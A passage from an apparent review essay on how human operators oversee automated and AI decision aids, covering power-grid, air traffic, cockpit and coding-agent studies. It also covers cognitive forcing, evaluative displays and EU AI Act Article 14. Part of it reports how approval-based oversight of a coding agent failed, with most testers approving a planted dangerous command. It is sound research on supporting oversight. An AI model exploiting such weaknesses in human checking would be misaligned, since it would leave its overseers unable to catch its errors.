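The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. This may have been sensible, even though it looks like poor calibration, because someone who gets a task right only 60% of the time while doing three others gains from either version. The researchers lowered the automation's reliability by changing how quickly it responded and how closely it kept to its targets, which the aviators may have had trouble noticing in such short trials.

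People can also use automation while still checking it. The aviators scored higher when they used it more, but they didn't report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it. The researchers recorded eye movements, which could help test this, but didn't include them in the analysis.

### How checking changes over hundreds of sessions

Data on AI programming agents cover a much longer period. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses how people supervise its agent Claude Code. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

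Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets the difference as users switching from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A new user who sees a bad action can refuse it when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some happened because the user had received enough help.

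The experienced users may also have differed from the other group to begin with. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable probably didn't stay that long. The data also don't show how many errors either group missed, so it's unclear whether the experienced users were right to check less.

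People sometimes check complex work less than simple work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This is a reason to check something else instead, such as the plan or the final result.

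### An AI tool in a Dutch grid control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has found a way to make this kind of checking manageable. Its GridOptions tool helps operators prevent congestion, where power lines would have to carry more than they safely can. Operators can often relieve a line at little cost by changing the connections inside substations to reroute power, but there are far too many combinations of connections to examine by hand.

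In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the tool's first version, which covered part of the grid with nine controllable substations. It could select 20 to 30 promising plans for each day, but they chose not to show operators a new set every day because people have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it on the real grid. If that took five minutes a plan, 25 new plans would take more than two hours every evening.

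The developers gave the operators a short, fixed list of plans. Each day, the computer calculates how every plan on the list would perform under the next day's forecast. The developers update the list less often, for example once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. They also compare new plans with the operators' own familiar solutions.

This lets operators work out once, when they aren't under pressure, how a plan affects the grid, so that each evening they only have to decide whether it suits the next day. That decision still depends on the forecast. Koster (2025), who observed TenneT operators during two half-shifts, describes in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* how operators have to search through several systems for a remedy when forecasts don't match actual conditions. Viebahn and colleagues list testing the plans afterwards against measured data as a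 possible extension. This would be useful because it would check the forecasts behind the tool's advice every day without taking up the operators' time.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a later evaluation with all eight senior operators who used the tool. Their trust was measured at 69 out of 100, which the paper calls moderate. Four operators completed every task without help, and the others finished with some assistance.

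The researchers also recorded three of the operators using the tool freely. All three started with the default plan, which involves no special switching. They found the hours and lines with too much load and decided that they needed a remedy before they displayed the tool's suggestions. However, they used the tool's own calculations to find the overloads, so a bad forecast would have misled them both when they identified the problem and when they considered solutions.

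Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps of opening a drawing of the substation and reading off the exact switches to change, because they already knew which switches these were. This shortcut is reasonable with a fixed list, since the switches for a given plan stay the same. It would be riskier just after an update, if a revised plan looked like an old one.

The evaluation shows that the operators could use the tool easily. It doesn't show whether they could tell when the tool was wrong because, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, none of the test situations included a poor suggestion from the AI. They also chose two of the three recorded operators for their excellent results in the first round.

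In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue that the project's planned closer cooperation between operators and AI should wait until the current version has sufficiently demonstrated its reliability, robustness and explainability. They don't say how much evidence would be sufficient. With one recommendation a day, a year of independent checks without an error would put the upper bound on the tool's error rate at about 0.8%. The year would need to include enough congested days, because the tool has few chances to make a mistake when no lines are overloaded.

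They also suggest letting operators enter their own remedies and compare them with the tool's. If operators entered theirs before looking at the tool's suggestions, they would be making the separate judgement needed to test the tool.

### Trusting an assistant with one check but not another

Operators can also check one of an aid's functions less and keep checking another. A small group of Swedish air traffic control experts did this when they helped design a digital assistant, described in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025). Two of the main participants had 25 and 35 years of experience, and a third had trained as a controller but never worked as one.

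They first considered an assistant that would resolve conflicts, where aircraft might come too close to each other. They saw little value in it, because the pilot of any other aircraft could ask for a new route at any time and they didn't know how the assistant would respond. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most conflicts and left them only the difficult ones.

The group then designed a more limited assistant for a flight from Norway to Poland. The flight would ideally go directly to its destination, but a restricted area is in the way, and a direct route can take up to 30 minutes to become clear. The assistant would keep testing the direct route and alert the controller when the route no longer crossed the restricted area. The controller would then take about ten seconds to check for conflicts with other aircraft. The participants trusted the assistant to test for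 restricted areas but not for conflicts.

Lundberg and colleagues offer two explanations, which the study can't separate. The assistant would use two tools that controllers already had, so the participants may have trusted one tool more than the other. Or they may have been more cautious about conflicts because those concern safety, whereas a direct route mainly saves fuel and reduces emissions.

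The first would fit Muir and Moray's finding that distrust doesn't spread between independent components, if controllers saw the two tools as separate. The division would also be a sensible place to start even if the assistant were equally reliable at both tasks. The participants were willing to hand over up to half an hour of repeated monitoring, but they kept a check that takes ten seconds and could prevent a collision.

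A handful of people in a workshop gave these opinions about a prototype. As the aviators showed, people's behavior may not match what they say about trust. The controllers might stop making the ten-second check after the assistant had found several hundred direct routes without a conflict.

### Calibrated trust or complacency

A controller who stopped checking the assistant's advice may have learned that it was dependable or may have stopped paying attention, and the number of checks doesn't show which. Similarly, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, but a perfect reviewer would have approved just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless.

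Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, so that one request had a known right answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% refused after seeing 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that the testers' approvals weren't working as a safety check. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people might be more careful with their own files. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

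According to the same article, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They were evidently still using some judgement, although people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have found a mistake. Someone who gets 200 requests a day would spend more than half an hour on them at ten seconds each, so approving them quickly may be reasonable for that person. But their employer can't count on those quick approvals to stop a dangerous command.

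To tell calibrated trust from complacency, one has to see whether people check more when there is more reason to. On the solvent tank, the difference might look like this:

| Situation | Operator with calibrated trust | Complacent operator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine alarm, long record without errors | Checks little | Checks little |
| Same alarm the day after work on the sensor | Checks the flow meters | Checks little |
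| First alarms after a software update | Returns to full assessments | Checks little |
| Staged false reading with a normal inflow | Usually rejects the advice | Usually follows the advice |

An observer who watched only routine alarms would see no difference between the two operators. Staged cases provide the clearest evidence, and a plant doesn't need many of them. If a crew catches 16 of 20 staged errors, its true detection rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but even its low end is well above the rate for Anthropic's testers. The crew should meet these cases in a simulator, or in another form where following the bad advice does no harm. Anthropic changed only the words on the screen, so approving the dangerous command never ran it.

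Once the record justifies less checking in routine cases, operators can assess a random sample of them instead of stopping. The sooner they want to notice that the aid has got worse, the larger the sample they need. Suppose the aid's error rate rises to 5%. An operator who assesses one alarm in ten, and catches 80% of the errors in those, will find the first error after 250 alarms on average, which takes a year on this tank. Assessing every second alarm would reduce this to 50 alarms, or about ten weeks.

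The computer should choose the sample of alarms to check, because operators would tend to pick alarms that look odd and leave out errors that look familiar. It should also hide its diagnosis of each alarm until the operator has written down their own.

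## Interfaces and procedures that call for a full assessment when it is needed

If operators fully assess one alarm in ten, chosen at random, they will not fully assess nine out of ten faulty-sensor alarms. A plant therefore also needs something that makes operators stop and assess the alarms that require it. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted displays and controls to do this by first making operators realise that a hasty response is risky, and then helping them reason through the problem. They mainly proposed that the computer should supply checked facts about how the plant is functioning and let the operator set the priorities.

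### Checked facts instead of advice

The proposal starts from a description of the plant at five levels. The lowest covers the physical equipment and its layout, and the second covers how each piece works. The third covers general functions such as cooling, the fourth covers balances of mass and energy, and the highest covers the plant's purposes, including production targets and safety limits. An operator looks one level up to find out why a piece of equipment is there, and one level down to find out how the plant performs a function.

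The computer compares the sensor readings with one another, with the known characteristics of the equipment and with the mass and energy balances. It also uses routine operating data to establish what is normal. It then shows where the plant departs from its intended state, without recommending anything.

On the solvent tank, the display might read "Level trend implies a surplus of 30 cubic metres an hour. Flow meters imply none." This gives the operator a reason to doubt the alarm before touching the valve. The designer didn't have to foresee a drifting level sensor, because the same comparison would also reveal a leak or a stuck flow meter. This is the main advantage over advice worked out in advance, which tends to fail in rare events.

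Rasmussen and Goodstein also wanted operators to know the reasons behind the design. Engineering manuals explain how equipment behaves but seldom why the designers chose it, and the person who knew may have moved to another job. The reasons matter when an operator considers overriding a protective device. Suppose the tank's pump switches off automatically when the level falls to 0.3 metres. To judge whether it is safe to bypass the switch for a few minutes, an operator needs to know whether it protects the pump or keeps air out of the equipment downstream.

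This freedom means more work for operators, who have to find the right display and decide on the response themselves. The 1987 paper argues for the design but doesn't test it.

It is hard to give operators facts without steering them at all, because someone has to decide how large a mismatch deserves attention. If each flow meter can be wrong by 5%, a mismatch of up to 3 cubic metres an hour may be only measurement error. But a level sensor that drifts by 10 centimetres an hour produces a mismatch of only 1 cubic metre an hour, so a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would miss the drift.

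### Dividing the work between designer and operator

Rasmussen and Goodstein described two ways to share decisions. The designer and the operator can pursue separate sub-goals, or they can carry out different sub-tasks of the same decision.

When the designer and the operators have separate sub-goals, the designer builds automatic protection for the plant and the operators keep production going within its limits. Neither needs the other's results, and their responsibilities are clear. But designers are rarely confident enough in the protection to leave it unsupervised, so they instruct operators to monitor it and step in if it fails. The operators then have to judge the designer's decision, and they can do so properly only if they know the reasons for it. The operators at Three Mile Island were in this position when they cut back the emergency water.

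When the sub-tasks are separate, as in many emergency procedures, operators make the diagnosis themselves because symptoms vary too much for the designer to list them all. They take the priorities and plan from the designer.

This arrangement becomes unreliable when operators have to follow the plan strictly. The designer planned for a typical event, but real events vary, and the equipment available depends on maintenance and on mistakes made during repairs. If a plan relies on five pieces of equipment that are each available 95% of the time, and their outages are unrelated, at least one will be unavailable in about 23% of events.

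Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore thought that operators should treat instructions as recommended practice and adapt them to the situation. To do this, operators need to know what the designer assumed. The tank's instruction could begin with "Assumes that the inflow meter reads well above 30." An operator can check this in a few seconds and, if the assumption is false, knows to stop and assess the situation.

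Adapting a plan also has risks, because an operator under pressure may change a sound plan for a bad reason. According to the paper, automatic control or strict procedures are acceptable where events move too fast or the consequences are too serious, and real systems are likely to combine the approaches.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Most later methods keep the computer's recommendation but change when or how operators see it. One method hides the recommendation until the operator has recorded a diagnosis or decision, then requires the operator to resolve any difference between the two. Researchers call this and similar methods "cognitive forcing" because they force people to think before accepting advice.

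In an influential 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing, Buçinca and colleagues had people either answer first or wait for the computer's recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) summarises this and related work as showing that the methods reduced overreliance but made the systems less pleasant to use. It also reviews an experiment in which explanations that people could explore interactively did not reduce overreliance, so getting people to engage with the computer's reasoning is not always enough.

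These results may not carry over to control rooms. Zhang and colleagues note that nearly all the research on recommendations used simple, artificial tasks and non-expert participants. Experienced operators can contribute more than non-experts before seeing the advice, but they may resent having to prove their expertise at every alarm.

The method also leaves the operator without help during the analysis, when they may need it most. At five minutes an alarm, using it for all 250 alarms a year on the solvent tank would take about 21 hours, compared with about two hours for one alarm in ten.

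It can also easily become a formality. An operator who types "excess inflow" every time, without looking at anything, will be right in 999 alarms out of 1,000. The operator's entries would almost always agree with the aid, and a supervisor might take this as evidence of careful work. It would be better to ask for something that varies from case to case, such as the current inflow reading and whether it accounts for the rise in level, so that the operator has to look at the evidence to answer.

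Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggested showing recommendations only after a pilot had decided independently. One compared this to crew discussions, where the captain should let the first officer speak first because the first officer will probably just agree if the captain names an airport.

### Evidence for and against each explanation

An aid can also present several explanations or courses of action, with the evidence for and against each, and leave the operator to choose. The researcher Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI". It makes sense when more than one explanation could fit the readings. For the high-level alarm on the tank, the display might show:

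| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The tank is filling and a flow meter is wrong | The level reading is climbing; excess inflow caused nearly all earlier alarms | Both flow meters read 30; neither has a recorded fault |
| The tank is steady and the level sensor is wrong | The two flow meters agree; a technician worked on the sensor yesterday | Sensor faults cause only one alarm in 1,000 |

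The operator has to weigh the evidence and look for a reading that would settle the question, in this case from the sight glass. The display shows the alternative, which a recommendation to close the valve does not. However, the display takes longer to read and is probably unnecessary when all the evidence supports the same conclusion.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the Dutch GridOptions tool as an application of this idea and expect it to reduce both over- and under-reliance. The tool's evaluation could not confirm this, because it included no poor suggestions for operators to catch.

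A list can also create false confidence if the true explanation isn't on it. Someone who has ruled out one of two explanations will naturally accept the other. The aid can reduce this risk by listing any readings that none of its explanations account for.

### Support during the analysis

An aid can also help with the earlier steps of a decision without supplying the final answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that Lindvall and colleagues developed for pathologists. It takes the user to parts of an image that may contain a tumour but doesn't show how it classified them. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, so if none of the suggested areas contains a tumour, the pathologist can be fairly sure that the rest of the image doesn't either. This setting also means that the pathologist has to look at more harmless areas.

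Another design, for diagnosing sepsis, suggests laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty about the patient. The equivalent for the tank would be a prompt to read the sight glass.

Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations with what they call continuous support in an experiment with 32 professional airline pilots. In a flight simulator, the pilots had to choose another airport after an engine failure, after a passenger's heart attack and after the closure of their destination. All of them had a table of nearby airports showing the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. The researchers gave eight pilots each of four versions:

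- The basic version showed only the table, and only once the emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also suggested up to three airports when the emergency began.
- The continuous version showed the table throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, but never recommended one.
- The combined version gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

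The airport closure tested whether pilots would consider factors missing from the computer's data. A power cut had closed Hamburg, and the computer recommended nearby Hanover. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was running out of room. The computer didn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything not shown in the table. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic.

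| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with the basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The difference between six pilots and one is reasonably good evidence that recommendations made this mistake more likely. The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. With groups of eight, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as six against four about 60% of the time, and at least as wide as six against three about 30% of the time.

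Only two pilots in the recommendation group considered the traffic, and both had put the recommendations aside to think for themselves. This is consistent with the argument for having operators answer first, but these two pilots chose to think for themselves and may have been more careful than the others anyway.

The continuous version influenced pilots even though it made no recommendations. It marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots with the basic version dismissed the wet runways as harmless or didn't mention them. Many who saw the red marks also considered the runways safe but found the marks hard to ignore. A display can therefore influence a decision through colour alone, which is a problem for Rasmussen and Goodstein's idea of neutral facts.

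Continuous support didn't slow the pilots down, although the researchers had expected it to. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. Many pilots with the combined version had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent diversion, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who hadn't prepared had to check the recommendation first.

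Timing started only when pilots called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out their preparation time. That time matters little on a quiet flight but could be a burden on a busy one.

Preparation also helped less when the emergency differed from the one the pilots had in mind. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved. When Hamburg closed, the pilots needed an airport near their destination, but most had prepared for an urgent landing. Decision times after the closure were similar for all four versions.

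Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Nearly all said that the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the basic version provided. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the computer's figures included, such as whether the remaining fuel counted the final reserve. These questions concern the designer's assumptions, which Rasmussen and Goodstein thought operators needed to know.

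### Cockpit assistants after 2024

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested other assistants for pilots. In its *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 11 of 14 pilots said that an assistant for choosing an airport helped them decide more quickly. This is encouraging, but pilots' impressions are weaker evidence than measured times, and faster decisions aren't necessarily better.

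A larger trial was part of JARVIS, an EU-funded project developing AI assistants for pilots, air traffic controllers and airports. DLR (2025) put 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Each pilot went through three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant followed the radio exchanges with air traffic control during taxiing and take-off, supported decisions during the cruise and helped prepare for landing.

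The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, strategic decisions, workload and awareness of the situation, and asked how much they trusted the assistant. The eye movements could show whether pilots still looked at the original data when the assistant offered an answer. Having pilots go through each situation twice works less well for testing whether they notice something unexpected, because they may remember it the second time.

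Neither DLR's announcement nor the EU's summary on CORDIS, *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, includes results from the trial. The project aimed to provide evidence of its benefits by mid-2026, according to CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*. Until the measurements are public, the trial can't support a claim either way about independent assessment.

### Taking over routine work when the controller is busy

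An assistant can also give people time for a full assessment by doing some of their other work. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the EU-funded CODA project designed for air traffic controllers. It can take on routine tasks, such as preparing a handover to another sector, while the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

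This is a division by sub-goals, but it reverses Rasmussen and Goodstein's example of a plant where the automatic system handled protection and the operators maintained production. CODA leaves protection to the person and helps to keep traffic flowing.

The assistant has three modes. In the manual mode, it monitors and informs. In the second, it proposes taking over a task and waits for approval. In the most active mode, it announces that it will take over a task and does so unless the controller vetoes it.

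The mode depends on traffic, the number of tasks and the controller's estimated mental state, which can come from measurements such as brain activity. The computer rates each as low, medium or high, both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

$$S = w_c X_c + w_p X_p$$

Here $X_c$ is the current rating from 1 to 3, $X_p$ is the predicted rating, and the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the score is 2.5 when traffic is medium now and predicted to be high. The highest of the three scores determines the mode, but it has to stay past a threshold for a set time so that the mode doesn't keep switching.

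The computer can't use the most active mode when its estimate of the controller's mental state is uncertain. This protects the controller's authority, but if the estimate becomes unreliable during a traffic peak, the controller has to start approving tasks again when there is least time for it.

The designers developed these rules in three workshops with expert controllers and students. In the last one, two expert controllers objected that a five-second veto was "much too short" and preferred 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it. Someone who has five seconds to notice a message, understand it and look at the traffic can hardly do more than a plausibility check.

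The controllers also warned against an assistant that needs constant checking: "You don't want to lose time by checking." The objection is reasonable, because an assistant can't free time for difficult decisions if supervising it takes as much time as it saves. The designers had already limited the assistant to non-critical tasks after the first workshop. From the controllers' warning and related comments, they concluded that controllers should start with light use of the assistant and that evaluations should include periods of medium or high workload. To make checking quicker, the assistant also briefly explains what has changed, which flight is affected and what the controller can still do.

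*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a March 2025 simulation with four controllers. For technical reasons, the prototype took over whole flights rather than separate tasks, so the simulation only indirectly tested the design Veyrié and colleagues describe. The controllers' vigilance and awareness of the situation improved, their stress and fatigue fell, and fewer conflicts between aircraft occurred during traffic peaks.

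The controllers' mental workload didn't change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to learning the system and partly to having to monitor the flights the AI was managing. A CODA news post lists workload among the improvements, but the more detailed presentation doesn't support that. Four controllers are too few to establish the other benefits, and the presentation doesn't report how often they caught a mistake by the AI.

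### Alerts for doubtful and unusual cases

Asking for a full assessment only when the aid is likely to be wrong would save the most time. The aid could display an alert when its confidence is low or when a case looks unlike those it learned from. The operator would then assess the evidence before considering the aid's recommendation.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in experiments, showing a model's confidence has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, so that, for example, the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. They caution that models can be wrong with high confidence.

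Even perfect calibration may not help detect rare faults. Suppose an aid that receives only the tank's level reading reports 99.9% confidence at every high-level alarm. It is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it reports the same confidence when the level sensor has failed, so an alert triggered by low confidence would never sound.

An alert for unusual cases has the same limitation if it uses the same data. The plant can reduce the problem by basing alerts on something other than the aid's judgement. Comparing the level with the flow meters would work here, as would a rule that calls for a full assessment after a software update or within a week of any work on the sensor.

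Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 cases are novel, and that an imperfect alert flags 60% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. It will flag 61 cases, 12 of them novel. At five minutes each, assessing the flagged cases takes about five hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000.

The alert will miss the other eight novel cases. About 0.9% of cases without an alert are novel, compared with 2% of all cases, but operators who assume the advice is safe when no alert appears may check these cases less than they would if the system had no alerts. The benefit in the 12 novel cases it flags then has to outweigh the harm in the eight it misses. Operators may also learn to dismiss the alert because of the 49 false ones, especially if nobody tells them which alerts were justified.

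The timing matters too, since an operator who hasn't been following events needs time to catch up. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids by Marot and colleagues in which the AI sends an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its available actions, but they report no measurements of how the alarm affects operators' decisions. An advance alarm seems much more useful than a warning at the moment of decision, but it requires the AI to predict where it will have difficulty.

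### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that the system enable these people to remain aware of it.

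The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't prescribe a particular method, such as hiding a recommendation until the operator has answered.

As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to those listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I.

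The EU set these later dates in an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU delayed the dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, so providers still had none for human oversight.

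Some of the systems operators use come under other rules. The guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amendment removed machinery from the Act's full high-risk regime and requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. The amendment also changed the EU's civil aviation regulation, so the dates above don't establish when an assistant for pilots or air traffic controllers would have to meet similar requirements.

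### Whether the power to override is enough

Formal authority to override a computer allows operators to make their own assessment but doesn't ensure that they do. The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had complete authority over where to land, but six of the eight who saw only recommendations still chose Hanover without considering the traffic. They were shown no reason to reject the advice.

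Operators also need time to use this power. If checking the flow meters and the maintenance log takes 30 seconds, an operator with five seconds to veto an action has to decide without them. An aid can wait for the operator's approval or act unless the operator vetoes the action. Both designs give the operator the final say, but if the operator is distracted, the first delays the action and the second carries it out.

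An organisation can further weaken operators' power to override the computer by how it treats mistakes. An operator who causes a spill by overriding correct advice will have to explain why, whereas one who follows wrong advice can say that the computer recommended it. If managers blame only the operator who overrode the advice, operators will have good reason to accept recommendations they doubt.

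Staged cases in a simulator can show whether operators are good at deciding when to disagree with the system, provided that some of its recommendations are right. An operator who rejects every second recommendation without looking at the evidence will catch half of the errors but also reject half of the correct advice.
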